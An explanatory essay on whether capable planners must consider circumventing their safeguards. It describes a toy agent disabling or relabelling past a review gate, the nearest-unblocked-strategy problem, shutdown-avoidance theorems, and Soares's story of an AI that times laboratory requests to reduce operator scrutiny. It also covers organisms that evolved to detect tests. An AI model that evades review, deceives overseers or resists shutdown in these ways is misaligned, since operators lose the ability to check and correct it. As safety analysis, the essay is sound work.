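# Can a general planner avoid considering ways around its own safeguards?

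## What it means for a planner to consider a way around a safeguard

A planner is a system that chooses actions by considering their consequences. Examples include chess programs, route finders and many of the software agents that companies now trust to write and release code. A safeguard is anything people set up to restrict, check or stop such a system, such as a rule, a review step or an off-switch. Safeguards often make a goal slower or harder to reach. Since a planner looks for efficient ways to reach its goals, the most efficient way will sometimes involve defeating or bypassing a safeguard, which is called circumvention.

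A capable planner may have to consider ways around its safeguards and then reject them, or engineers may be able to build one that never considers them. The planner's safety is limited by the check that rejects such plans in the first case, and by whatever keeps it from generating them in the second. These two mechanisms fail in different ways, and engineers have to build and test them differently.

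A good deal of the disagreement hangs on the word "consider", which covers at least five things. A small example keeps them apart.

### A software change and a review gate

Suppose an agent must put a software change live. A review gate blocks unreviewed changes, and the people who run the system intend every change to go through it. The agent has four actions. Submitting the change for review deducts 4 points from the agent's score, switching off the gate deducts 1, and relabeling the change as exempt from review deducts 2. Deploying the change deducts nothing but works only after one of the other three actions. Getting the change live adds 10 points, counted once.

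There are 4 plans of one action, 16 of two and 64 of three, so 84 in all. Of these, 27 get the change live. The best plan by each route is:

| Plan | Cost | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Submit for review, then deploy | 4 | 6 |
| Relabel as exempt, then deploy | 2 | 8 |
| Switch off the gate, then deploy | 1 | 9 |

(A spare "deploy" costs nothing, so a few three-action plans tie with these.)

Ghallab, Nau and Traverso informally describe planning as choosing and organizing actions for some purpose, and note that this requires predicting what the actions will do. In *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, Nau says that deliberation implies a representation of the problem, a solver and an end to aim at. Here, the end is to get the change live at the lowest cost, and the representation is the agent's model of which actions make "deploy" work. The solver does two jobs that need to be distinguished. Proposal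 generates a candidate plan, and evaluation works out how good that plan is. Some planners also have a filter, which can reject a plan after it has been proposed.

A program can propose every plan when there are only 84, but not in larger tasks. With a hundred possible actions and ten steps per plan, there are 10²⁰ plans, so something has to determine which few the program proposes. Most of the dispute is about this proposal step.

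### Five senses of "considering"

Take the sentence "the agent considered switching off the gate". It could mean any of the following.

1. The agent represents the safeguard. Its model of the world includes a gate that blocks unreviewed changes.
2. The agent represents a violation of the safeguard. Its model also covers what happens when the gate is off, namely that an unreviewed change goes through.
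3. The agent proposes a plan that violates the safeguard. "Switch off the gate, then deploy" turns up among its candidates.
4. The agent evaluates that plan, and gets 10 − 1 = 9.
5. The agent chooses the plan and carries it out.

A system can do any one of the first four and stop there. If an engineer asks the agent what would happen if the gate failed, the agent has to represent a violation to answer, but it doesn't have to propose one. If a crude filter discards all candidate plans that contain the gate-off action before the agent scores them, the agent has proposed those plans but never evaluated them. People who say that an agent "must consider" circumvention often have good grounds for the claim in one of these senses, then draw conclusions about another.

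Choosing a violation doesn't require the other four either. Some systems behave as if they chose actions for their consequences, but forecast nothing. *Consequentialist cognition*, a page on the online encyclopedia Arbital, whose AI safety entries are largely by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a program that learns the video game Pong. The program may have no model of what moving the paddle will do, and may only be repeating whatever won last time. An agent whose training had rewarded it for skipping reviews could keep skipping them in the same way, without generating or scoring any candidates. Or it might have learned only that changes labeled "exempt" go live sooner, and so bypass a gate that its model does not contain. The absence of any thought about circumvention is therefore poor evidence that an agent is complying with its safeguards.

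Moral philosophy has a version of the distinction between proposing and choosing. Williams (1973), in *A critique of utilitarianism*, described a kind of person for whom certain acts are unthinkable. The sign of this may be that they "simply would not come into his head". Such a person finds it dishonourable even to count the act among the alternatives, so his objection applies at the proposal step, before any choice. Van Schaijik (2011), in *The effects of thinking the unthinkable*, quotes the passage with approval. He grants that the attitude can look like a cowardly refusal to think a hard case through, but believes that it normally reflects a sound sense of how little one person knows and is responsible for.

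### Rejecting the 9-point plan and never generating it

Three agents can all end up sending the change to review, and they get there by different means.

Agent A proposes and evaluates all 84 plans. A filter then removes the 70 that include switching off the gate or relabelling the change, leaving 14, the best of which is worth 6. Agent B can build plans from only two actions, "submit for review" and "deploy". It proposes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 plans, the same 14 that survive A's filter. Both agents pick the same plan, so an observer could not tell them apart by their actions alone.

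Agent A, though, still generates the 9-point plan and ranks it first, and only the filter keeps A from carrying it out. If the filter crashes, A switches off the gate. If the filter blocks plans that switch off the gate but not plans that relabel the change, A relabels the change and scores 8. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes this pattern, of which A is a small example: a search settles on the plan most like the forbidden one that the prohibition doesn't cover. Agent B generates no such plan, but this depends on its list of actions. If someone later adds "edit the deployment settings" and one of those settings controls the gate, B can propose a violation and has no filter to stop it.

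Agent C has every action available and no filter, but its evaluation deducts points from any plan that bypasses review. Switching off the gate scores 9 before the deduction and the reviewed plan scores 6, so C chooses review if the deduction is more than 3. With a deduction of 5, for example, switching off the gate scores only 4. Then the reviewers get busy, and going through review subtracts 8 points instead of 4. The reviewed plan is now worth 2, so C switches off the gate, whereas agents A and B would accept the 2 points. With a deduction of this sort, the agent will bypass review whenever the reviewed plan scores low enough.

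"Never" is strictly true of agent B, because no sequence of its actions touches the gate. Many systems instead draw candidate plans at random from a proposal distribution, which gives the probability of generating each possible plan. Such a system can rarely generate a plan and still choose it, if it draws enough candidates. Suppose the gate-off plan comes up once in a thousand draws. An agent that draws ten candidates will propose it about 1% of the time. An agent that makes a thousand independent draws will propose it at least once about 63% of the time, and if it then ranks its candidates by worth alone, one appearance is enough for the plan to be chosen.

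### The non-adversarial principle

Yudkowsky made the preference for agents like B a design rule. According to Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, the builders of a sufficiently advanced AI should design it so that it never comes into conflict with its human operators. For planners, this means that people should never run a computation that searches for ways to hurt them.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons why designers should not let an AI search for ways around its safeguards. First, everything that happens inside the machine follows from its design, even when the machine rewrites its own code, so the designers have made a mistake as soon as it starts a computation that works against them. Even if the computation finds nothing, they have wasted computing power on it. Second, designers who rely on the search failing are assuming that they have thought of every way out, but the search may cover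 kinds of strategy they never considered. His example is a computer with no network connection that produces mobile-phone signals by carefully timing its own memory accesses. He adds that even this is a poor example, because people can expect any route they can write down.

The argument from waste is weak, since the waste in the software example is only 70 extra sums. The argument from unforeseen routes is much stronger, but its strength depends on the number of possible plans. Agent A is adequate for a planner as small as the one in the example, because an engineer can print all 84 plans and check the filter against each of them, but no one can do this for a system that plans over the open internet.

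Engineers who follow the principle should still use safeguards, such as keeping an AI under development off the network. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear power station, which has a containment shell even though its operating plan never calls for the core to melt. If the disconnection ever turns out to have been necessary, the engineers should be astonished and look for the assumption that failed.

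### Directing, limiting and opposing

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* sorts the ways of getting good behaviour out of an advanced system under three names.

Directing a system means giving it aims that lead its search in a domain to results its builders are glad of. A directed version of the deployment agent would value the review itself, because someone competent would have looked at the change, and its search through all 84 plans would return the one with the review. Agent C's flat deduction is a clumsy attempt at this.

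A limited system does not think or act in domains where its builders have not got its aims right. Agent B is limited because it cannot plan over gates and labels. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* applies the same idea to a much more ambitious case, an AI that models minds in no more detail than an approved class of models permits but might still be extremely good with material objects and technology.

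Opposing a system means assuming that it would do the wrong thing if it could, and trying to stop it. A password on the gate's switch is opposition. Agent A's filter also counts as opposition, even though it is inside the agent, because the agent has already searched for a bypass and found one by the time the filter discards it. Yudkowsky accepts opposition only as a fallback, added after directing or limiting has already worked.

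Only limiting requires that a planner never consider ways around its safeguards. A well-directed system may search anywhere, including among ways to disable its own safeguards, because its builders would not mind what it found. The non-adversarial principle therefore allows two quite different goals. Builders can aim for a planner that considers a bypass and finds no reason to use it, or for one that never considers a bypass at all.

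Designers must also decide whether a system should actively maintain its safeguards or only leave them alone. In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* (2017), Yudkowsky recommends starting with the more modest aim, an AI that leaves its safeguards alone and has no incentive to change how they work. An AI with the goal of keeping its off-switch working might report or repair a damaged switch, but it might also substitute its own idea of what an off-switch should do. He makes an exception for systems that rewrite their own code or build other agents. Such a system needs some positive motive to carry its safeguards over, because a system indifferent to a piece of safety code would tend to leave it out of the next version, as it would any other code that didn't serve its goal.

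On Arbital, Yudkowsky calls the implementation of the principle "a major open problem". It is hard because the searches people want contain searches they do not want. A system that looks hard enough for ways to fetch coffee will by default also look for ways to avoid being switched off, since it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. Directing the search tends to replace one problem with another. If the designers give the AI a preference for having an off-switch, it acquires a reason to keep anyone from pressing it. If they add a preference for the switch being pressed whenever the operators want that, it acquires a reason to influence what the operators want. Limiting the search is also difficult, because an accurate model of the world will tend to include the off-switch whether or not anyone wants it there. Agent B avoids these problems because a person wrote out its two actions by hand, but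 a planner that has to cope with unfamiliar situations cannot rely on such a list.

### The main views

The most pessimistic position is that a thorough search will find the ways around a safeguard because they exist and they work. Nate Soares, in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), adds that a system trained against certain thoughts can reassemble them from permitted ones, using the same general reasoning methods that make it useful. Engineers who work with action masks, rules that remove actions from a planner's options before it chooses, hold that a forbidden action need not enter the search at all. Another proposal is to shorten the planner's horizon, the number of steps ahead for which it counts consequences, so that any benefit from disabling a safeguard would come too late to count. Some researchers think this picture of search is misleading because, in capable minds, learned habits and values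 determine which plans come up, and a mind with the right ones would rarely have reason to think of circumventing a safeguard.

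## The case that thorough search finds ways around safeguards

The argument that a capable planner will find ways around its safeguards has four steps.

1. The planner chooses among plans by their consequences, and prefers plans that achieve more of its goal at less cost.
2. In some situations, a safeguard makes the goal costlier or less certain.
3. In those situations, a step that removes or avoids the safeguard improves the plan, as long as the step costs less than it saves.
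4. A search that is good at finding steps that improve plans will find this one.

If all four hold, the planner will at least propose and evaluate a way around its safeguards, though a filter may stop it from carrying out the plan.

The argument doesn't assume that the planner dislikes being controlled. In the software example, where an agent has to get a change past a review gate, the agent loses 4 points for going through review and 1 for switching off the gate. Steps 2 and 3 rely only on that difference. If the agent lost 5 points for switching off the gate, it would gain nothing by doing so. Step 1 excludes systems like the Pong program, which may only repeat whatever won last time. Step 4 is the hardest to defend, but steps 2 and 3 also need some support, since the argument would matter little if safeguards rarely got in the way.

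### Instrumental convergence and the power-seeking theorems

Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so planners with very different goals will tend to share them. The usual example is staying in operation. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, so a planner can have this aim without any instinct for survival.

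Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved theorems supporting part of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They work with Markov decision processes, in which an agent's actions move it between states with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy chooses actions that collect as much reward as possible. One of their results covers agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time, so only where they end up matters. If such an agent could settle in several different states, then for any one of those states, most reward functions make it optimal to settle in a different one. Shutdown is one such state, since the agent can never leave it, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown altogether.

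"Most" has a technical meaning in this theorem. If the numbers in any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many shufflings favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it. For example, if an agent can settle in four states, one of which is shutdown, and the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of these, and in the other eighteen the best policy avoids it. With a thousand such states, shutdown would be best in only one shuffling in a thousand. Turner and colleagues make the same point about the video game Pac-Man. If the maze and ghosts stay the same but the usual score is removed, most reward functions still favour staying alive, because dying leads to a single "game over" state and surviving keeps thousands of other outcomes within reach.

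The proofs assume a finite number of states, an agent that can see exactly which state it is in, and a policy that is truly optimal. Designers of real systems also usually try to specify good rewards rather than shuffling them, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. An appendix shows that seeking power can be a detour, with an example in which one of two routes gives the agent more power but is optimal with probability only one third when the rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues state that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, examines how far theorems of this kind bear on the likelihood of an AI catastrophe.

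The assumption of optimality was stronger than necessary. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extended the result to many decision procedures whose goals can be changed by adjusting a parameter. One such procedure draws a few plans at random and picks the best. Turner has since come to regard optimal policies as a misleading picture of the AI systems people are likely to build.

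These theorems are about which behaviour a goal rewards, so they support steps 2 and 3. They don't establish step 4 or show that an agent must have thought about its off-switch, because whether a policy is optimal doesn't depend on how the agent arrived at it. They also apply much better to off-switches than to review gates. Being switched off removes nearly all of an agent's options, whereas an agent that goes through review keeps them all and loses only 4 points. For a safeguard like the gate, the case for steps 2 and 3 rests only on the arithmetic of the example.

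### Nearest unblocked strategy

Penalizing one way around a safeguard can lead the agent to choose another. If the engineers deduct 20 points from any plan that switches off the gate, the best such plan falls from 9 points to −11. The agent then relabels the change for 8 points, as agent A did when its filter covered only the gate. A penalty of 2,000 points would lead to the same choice.

In general, the planner now maximizes

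U(p) − λ·[p ∈ B],

where U(p) is the worth of plan p, B is the list of penalized plans, λ is the size of the penalty, and the bracket equals 1 for a plan on the list and 0 for any other. Once λ is large enough, the planner simply takes the best plan outside B. If any circumvention missing from the list is worth more than the best compliant plan, the planner will choose a circumvention. A nearly complete list may therefore be little better than a short one. If there are a thousand ways around a gate and the engineers have listed 990, the planner still has ten to choose from, and only one has to be worth more than review.

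Arbital gives three preconditions for the problem.

The first is that the system searches by some criterion, such as consequences, so whatever made the blocked plan rank highly also makes similar plans rank highly.

The second condition is that the domain has too many possible actions for anyone to be sure of having described all the neighbours of a forbidden one. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet this condition. If a program is forbidden to play in the centre, its designers can check that none of the remaining squares does the same job. The software example doesn't meet it either, since adding relabelling to the list leaves review as the best plan. Chemistry does, because a ban on one drug leaves many other molecules with much the same effect.

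The third is that the designers have not captured exactly what they value. Chess is rich, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody needs to keep patching how it evaluates positions. But if a bad chess program keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board, a rule against that may only lead it to move the queen to the left edge.

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem on Arbital with a story about an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. Its programmers give it more computing power, and it begins to plan how to give people heroin. They notice in time and penalize it for administering heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalize every prohibited drug, and it starts work on a new one. When they forbid it to drug people by force, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay humans to do so, and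 then to advertise voluntary drug use. After they penalize persuasion, it goes back to helping with the garbage and everything seems fine. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains directly, it has become too capable for the programmers to edit it against its will.

The story is invented, and Yudkowsky adds that it need not end badly if the AI keeps checking new kinds of plan with its users. The story is most useful for showing why good behaviour after a patch is weak evidence about a more capable version of the same system. Each patch passes when the programmers test the AI against the options it has at the time, and fails only when the AI becomes able to think of more options.

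Engineers don't have to write such literal patches. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that is told not to break white vases and then breaks a blue one. The post suggests giving the robot a varied set of prohibitions, such as not vacuuming the cat and not using bleach on paintings, and having it infer what they have in common. Ideally, it would then work out that it also shouldn't imprison small children. The author later said that he no longer really agreed with the post. One reader thought the problem was artificial, because a boy whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break other things. The reader saw no reason why patches for a human-level AI should be cruder.

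This is a good objection to the vase example and to any argument that treats prohibitions as literal lists, but it is weaker against a planner that searches thoroughly. Arbital answers that a simple word can name a category with a very complicated boundary. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of poisonous molecules has no simple description, and a few labelled examples are unlikely to define it. A learned concept of "bypassing review" could classify nearly every plan correctly and still get a few wrong. The planner would then favour those few, since they keep the advantage of a bypass and avoid the penalty.

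### Eurisko

People sometimes cite Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University, as a real case of this pattern. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how Lenat entered the program in the 1981 national championship of Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Most entrants built about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko ran some 10,000 simulated battles, arrived at a fleet of ninety-six ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and won easily.

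Lenat later described one of the loopholes Eurisko had found. The rules required each fleet to hold back a minimum share of its tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko's heuristics led to the idea of using warships as tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones at the rear. The rules allowed this, though other players had done it only in desperation. The organizers made the exchange slower for 1982, but according to Lenat, the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed. In one new design, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility. Lenat told Johnson that he won again that year, and that the organizers threatened to discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

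The history is more complicated than this account suggests. Lenat read Eurisko's results each morning, encouraged the promising ideas and weeded out mistakes, and he credited the 1981 win 60% to himself and 40% to the program. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suggests that even 40% is probably generous, and that Eurisko was a tool for calculations that Lenat would have found tedious by hand. Housman's 1982 draft of the rule changes, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, confirms that the armoured "Rocks" won tournaments in 1981. Housman gives game balance as the reason for the changes, and complains that some games had run for more than 400 turns. The evidence for Eurisko's second win, in 1982, seems to come largely from Lenat himself. The blog *Hobby Pages* (2025) could not find a listing of the 1982 fleet. It also reports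 that the 1981 runner-up had a similar fleet, which would have beaten all the conventional ones.

Even if Lenat's account is accurate, the self-sinking ship isn't much like the warship tender. In Eurisko's case, loopholes came back after a rule change, and a person helped look for them. Johnson reports a smaller incident that is closer to circumvention. Eurisko gave each of its heuristics, or rules of thumb, a score for worth. Lenat noticed that one new heuristic's score kept rising, though it did nothing useful. It looked for concepts with high scores and entered its own name as their creator. The scores were meant to separate useful rules from useless ones, and this rule got around them. However, it arose through mutation and selection, and Johnson describes nothing like a forecast or a comparison of plans. A safeguard therefore failed in a case where step 1 of the argument doesn't apply.

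### Whether a thorough search must evaluate circumventions

Most tasks have far too many plans for a planner to examine them all, so step 4 can't depend on a thorough planner examining every plan.

Branch-and-bound, a standard search method, is thorough in that it always finds a best plan, but it doesn't have to examine every plan. It divides the plans into groups and calculates an upper limit on the value of the plans in each group. If a group's limit is no higher than the value of the best plan found so far, the method discards the group without examining its members.

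The 84 plans in the software example form four groups of 21 when sorted by first action. If no penalties apply, subtracting the cost of the first action from 10 gives a simple ceiling for each group.

| First action | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Submit for review | 6 |
| Relabel as exempt | 8 |
| Switch off the gate | 9 |
| Deploy | 10 |

If the planner starts with the reviewed plan, worth 6, it can ignore the rest of the first group but has to open the other three. If it starts with the plan to switch off the gate and deploy, worth 9, it can discard the first two groups, 42 plans in all, including the reviewed plan. The method skips plans that cannot score well, and here the circumventions score best. A planner of this kind will therefore always consider the best circumvention, though it may skip the compliant plan.

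The result changes if the planner's objective includes agent C's deduction of 5 points for any plan that bypasses review. The ceiling for switching off the gate drops to 4, and the ceiling for relabelling drops to 3. A planner that has already found the reviewed plan can now discard both groups without examining the plans in them. It still has to examine the "deploy" group, but it can discard the bypasses there in the same way, one action later. It therefore doesn't follow that a thorough planner must evaluate circumventions, since it can discard them in groups if its objective gives all of them a low ceiling. However, a bypass that the deduction doesn't cover keeps its high ceiling, so the planner has to look at it.

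A planner can also miss a good plan because the plan is hard to find. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues imagine a state where the number of possible actions is a one followed by ten billion zeros. Two of the actions lead somewhere special and the rest all lead to the same place. An agent that learns by trying actions at random would almost certainly never discover those two. Some ways around a safeguard may be just as obscure, and a planner of modest ability would miss them. But others are obvious. An agent that knows how its review gate works, for example, can easily notice that the gate has a switch. More capable planners also don't try actions at random, so they may find routes that earlier systems missed.

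### Christiano's reply

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted nearly all of the argument when he answered it on Arbital's page. A system that maximizes some quantity minus an improvised penalty looked "totally doomed" to him, and he saw the nearest unblocked strategy problem as one more reason not to build one. He concluded that people who want something they cannot define explicitly must build a system that doesn't maximize an explicitly defined quantity. He expected reasonable engineers to look for workable designs and avoid hopeless ones. He also suspected that AI researchers who dismiss the problem often mean that sophisticated systems will not pursue explicitly represented goals at all.

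Yudkowsky tried to find a claim on which he and Christiano clearly differed. He proposed the question of whether advanced agents will be consequentialists, or will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space", and said he thought they would. He guessed that Christiano would point to approval agents, Christiano's design for a system that takes the action its overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky bet that such agents would also turn out to maximize over a rich space once someone spelled out how they work.

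An approval agent that searches millions of plans for the one with the highest predicted rating will tend to land on plans that the prediction overrates, and these could easily include a way around review that the predictor scores as harmless. An agent that compares only a handful of the kind of actions a careful person would suggest has far less opportunity to do this, though it is also less likely to find plans that no person would have thought of. Christiano is right that nobody has to build a planner that maximizes an objective with a list of patches attached, but his reply leaves open whether a system can be highly capable without a thorough search somewhere inside it.

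### Dangerous plans and dangerous planners

In a long written conversation in September 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed whether the danger comes from something in the planner's character, such as its drives, or from planning itself.

Yudkowsky asked Ngo to imagine a broken time machine that has no mind or wishes, but whose outputs always happen to lead to more paperclips. Its outputs would still include whatever stopped people from interfering, because stopping them leads to more paperclips. Ngo then described a planner that only solves hypothetical problems and writes its plans down for people to read. Yudkowsky granted that it might be somewhat safer, but argued that if someone gave it the real situation as its next hypothetical, its plans would be as dangerous as those of a system that wanted something. He thought the danger was already in "the structure of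 planning".

This is a good answer to the suspicion that the argument treats machines as scheming people. The ranking of plans in the software example depends only on the goal, the costs and how the gate works, so a spreadsheet would rank them the same way. But the time machine is a poor guide to which plans a real planner generates, because it has no proposal step. It is stipulated to produce outputs that work, as if it had already looked everywhere, so the thought experiment assumes step 4 and cannot support it.

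Ngo asked Yudkowsky why it should be hard to train a search process with blind spots. Yudkowsky first replied that he expects a superintelligence not to miss any strategy that people can see. That is reasonable to expect of a planner better than people at everything, but the reply doesn't apply to weaker planners. Ngo later said that existing systems already outperformed people at quite a few tasks without any search general enough to attempt a takeover, and Yudkowsky agreed.

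In his other reply, Yudkowsky argued that nobody can train a system to be very good at driving red cars and expect it to be unable to drive blue ones, because the two skills have too much in common. He believes the skills for solving hard technical problems overlap in the same way with the skills for outmanoeuvring people. Ngo asked whether training could at least shift the balance, so that a system spent 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky thought 1% was far too much. In his view, a system that designs molecular machines would have to spend so little time considering ways to kill its operators that it never finished the thought.

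The comparison with cars is an analogy, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had trouble explaining the reasons behind it. It also supports a weaker conclusion than "must". When Ngo summarized him as saying that an AI able to solve such problems would need a very general search, Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that very little is necessary across all possible designs and that his claim was about the designs current methods are likely to reach first. He allowed that one could in principle build a driver that can drive red cars but not blue ones. He answered "Perhaps, but not by default" when asked whether an AI could be superhuman at nanotechnology but not at manipulating people.

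Early in the conversation, he guessed that the first workable solution would be 98% not thinking about dangerous topics that the task doesn't require, and 2% thinking about a dangerous topic without coming up with a strategy that kills everyone.

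## The case that general reasoning rebuilds forbidden thoughts from permitted ones

Yudkowsky guessed that the safety of the first workable systems would come mostly from their not thinking about dangerous topics. The obvious way to achieve this is to penalize a system during training whenever it shows signs of planning its way around a safeguard, until it no longer has such thoughts. Soares wrote *Deep Deceptiveness* against this idea, after researchers at large AI companies had suggested to him that they could simply train an AI not to be deceptive, with a decent chance of success. Deceiving the people who review a system's work is one way around that safeguard, and Soares treats it as one example of a wider problem.

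He sets aside two familiar worries: that developers can't read a system's thoughts well enough to penalize the right ones, and that the penalties may teach it to hide its thoughts from the tools that read them. He supposes that the training has worked, and that the AI has internal mechanisms that detect the beginnings of a deceptive thought and shut it down. He then tells a story in which this AI still gets around its operators.

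### The wet-laboratory story

The AI is designing something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, and it sends instructions for experiments to a biology laboratory that people run. The operators inspect unusually long instructions and often discard them, which takes time.

The AI cannot think about this review. Thinking about how the operators check its work is a first step towards deceiving them, so the training has suppressed that as well. The developers have also kept rejected instructions out of its memory so that it wouldn't learn to resist interruption. It can see only that longer instructions have led to longer delays. Its next batch is the longest yet, and extrapolating from past delays gives a more than 1% chance that the batch will lock up the laboratory for 200 years. The developers have trained it to be careful about accidents on that scale, so it investigates.

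The AI finds that delays also grow when the instructions are unfamiliar, and that they vary with the kind of questions the operators ask that day. The next step would be to think about the operators, but the inhibition blocks it. Another part of the AI, which watches for stalled work, detects only that a line of reasoning found an interesting correlation and didn't follow it up. It treats this as an ordinary fault and restarts the reasoning, which stalls again.

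The AI then restates the problem in an abstract form, solves it there and translates the answer back, a method that has worked on other problems. It builds a graph in which some nodes stand for operators and the connection weights stand for how carefully each operator tends to check. The AI uses the same format for strategy games and network routing, and the inhibition has never had to operate on it. A brute-force search of the graph returns a plan to wait for a particular weekday and send the long request after a dozen or so much smaller ones. The AI has found a way to reduce scrutiny without ever having the thought "avoid review".

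Soares then has the AI translate the solution back into laboratory terms to find out what had gone wrong. The solution translates cleanly, so the AI hadn't lacked any knowledge. The AI can now tell that its thoughts fail on certain topics, and it starts to repair that too.

### What the story is meant to establish

Soares calls the story "rather fanciful" and doesn't expect real systems to think this way. He uses it to support the general claim that whether deceiving the operators would help is a fact about the world, not a property of the AI's thoughts. If the operators check less carefully on some days, that is true however the AI represents it, and an AI that is good at discovering useful facts can discover this one in many ways. A trained inhibition covers only some of those ways and can, in Soares's words, "fail to bind to the abstractly-represented plan".

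This differs slightly from the nearest unblocked strategy problem, in which an AI switches to a different plan. The AI in the laboratory carries out the kind of plan the training was supposed to prevent, and the inhibition fails to stop it because of the form in which the AI worked it out. Developers could try to extend the inhibition to graphs, but Soares thinks interfering with such general methods would cripple the AI.

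Soares also argues that developers may not catch the problem early, while the deceptions are small. A method such as restating problems can develop in many small steps on harmless tasks and produce a deception only once it is fully formed. Making a young AI honest could therefore be easy but would reveal little about the same AI later. He compares such an AI to people who would refuse to stab a hundred civilians but might still drop a bomb that kills tens of thousands. Their aversion is tied to the concrete act, although they do know what the bomb will do.

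Soares argues for some steps of the case and only illustrates the others with a story. He argues that circumvention can be useful to an AI whatever it is thinking, and that a useful AI needs general methods of troubleshooting and restating problems. The story illustrates the claims that the AI would treat its blocked thoughts as a fault, that the restated problem would escape the inhibition, and that a search would then succeed. Soares defends the story by saying that an AI's thoughts have to be organized somehow, and that any other organization would have some other weakness. This makes it plausible that gaps exist, but gives little indication of how often an AI would fall into one. The events in the laboratory also depend on a lot of bad luck, including an absurd forecast that the AI makes only because its developers removed the rejections from its memory. Soares anticipates this objection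 and says the missing memories represent whatever the developers of a real system fail to foresee.

A later reviewer on the same page praised the argument and asked for a version that relied less on stories. Jose's *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* (2023) comes closer, with a real case from research on simulated organisms. In 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his organisms replicated. After each mutation, he paused the simulation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Eventually, organisms evolved that recognized the test environment, stopped replicating there, and resumed afterwards. When Ofria made the test harder to recognize, organisms evolved that sped up at random, so they sometimes passed. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line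 of descent in the main simulation and eliminating any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

These organisms had no thoughts to inhibit. Their behavior evolved because variants that passed the test and then replicated quickly left more descendants. Jose argues that an AI in use could do something similar by trying different ways of thinking and keeping whatever succeeds at its task. That requires the AI to keep learning from its results, or at least to record them. If it does, a monitor that looks for deceptive thoughts would find none, and developers would need to check outcomes, as Ofria did.

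### Xu's question

The researcher Mark Xu read a draft of *Deep Deceptiveness* and asked why the nearest route the inhibition doesn't block would be a translation into graphs rather than "something far more mundane". Soares called this a fine question and left it open.

The AI could also take a more mundane route. Its records already show that laboratories start sooner on short, familiar-looking instructions, so it could get into the habit of disguising unfamiliar experiments as variations on old ones, much as the deployment agent might learn that changes labelled "exempt" go live sooner. This requires no stalled thoughts, no graph and no insight into its own mind, so circumvention would take much less intelligence than the story suggests. But weaker systems would tend to pick up such a habit too, and developers could then notice it and train against it. The prediction that an AI could seem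 honest through all its early training and then suddenly stop depends on routes that only a more capable system can find, so Soares does need something like the exotic route in the story.

Xu also objected that, in his experience, people who hope for honest AI mostly want to train it to report its internal reasoning faithfully rather than rely on penalties for deceptive behaviour. Soares said he had met researchers who thought penalties alone might plausibly work. He also expected that, as the AI became more capable, shallow training in honest reporting would break down in the same way, because the AI might understand its own reasoning well and still not care about reporting it.

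### Two ways out

Soares doesn't think the problem is insoluble, and gives two kinds of solution. One is to build an AI whose goals deception would never serve. It could wonder "with all its might" whether to deceive its operators and still be harmless, since the right answer would be no. In Arbital's terms, this is directing the system.

The other option is to ensure that the AI never combines its methods in a way that reveals the benefit of deception. Soares believes that people have this in mind when they expect honesty to be easy to train, and that it requires understanding the AI's thinking far better than they suppose. Developers would have to know which methods the AI has and how it is recombining them. He suggests that they approve the domains it may think about in advance. The AI would also alert them whenever a clever new combination of methods sharply raised its predicted chance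 of success, and a large team of competent people would review each alert.

In the laboratory story, such an alert might well have gone off when the graph search returned its answer. It would also go off for real discoveries, which often combine methods in a new way that makes success much more likely. Reviewers would have to tell the two cases apart, and in the story their evidence would be a weighted graph.

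### Whether an AI could want to be honest

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that the example was doomed from the start. The AI in the story wants to solve its engineering problem and applies all its intelligence to that, while only a set of reflexes keeps it honest. If the AI also had an equally strong desire to be honest with its operators, and endorsed that desire on reflection, it would look for subtle ways its plans might mislead people and be as glad to fix them as to fix an engineering flaw.

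Another reader compared such an AI to people who run a business by strict rules. If somebody suggested that they turn their problem into a search through a network of nodes and hire contractors to carry out the result, people who cared about the rules would ask whether this was just a way around them. They would refuse to go ahead unless they could check the result.

Byrnes used the example of a hot stove to explain where a desire of this kind might come from. Someone who has burned a hand comes to dislike the thought of touching the stove. Wanting to touch it makes touching it more likely, so the person comes to dislike wanting to, which is a preference about their own preferences. Byrnes wasn't sure that punishing an AI for deceptive motives would have the same effect. He noted that most people find ice cream rewarding, but some endorse their desire for it and others regard it as an urge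 to resist.

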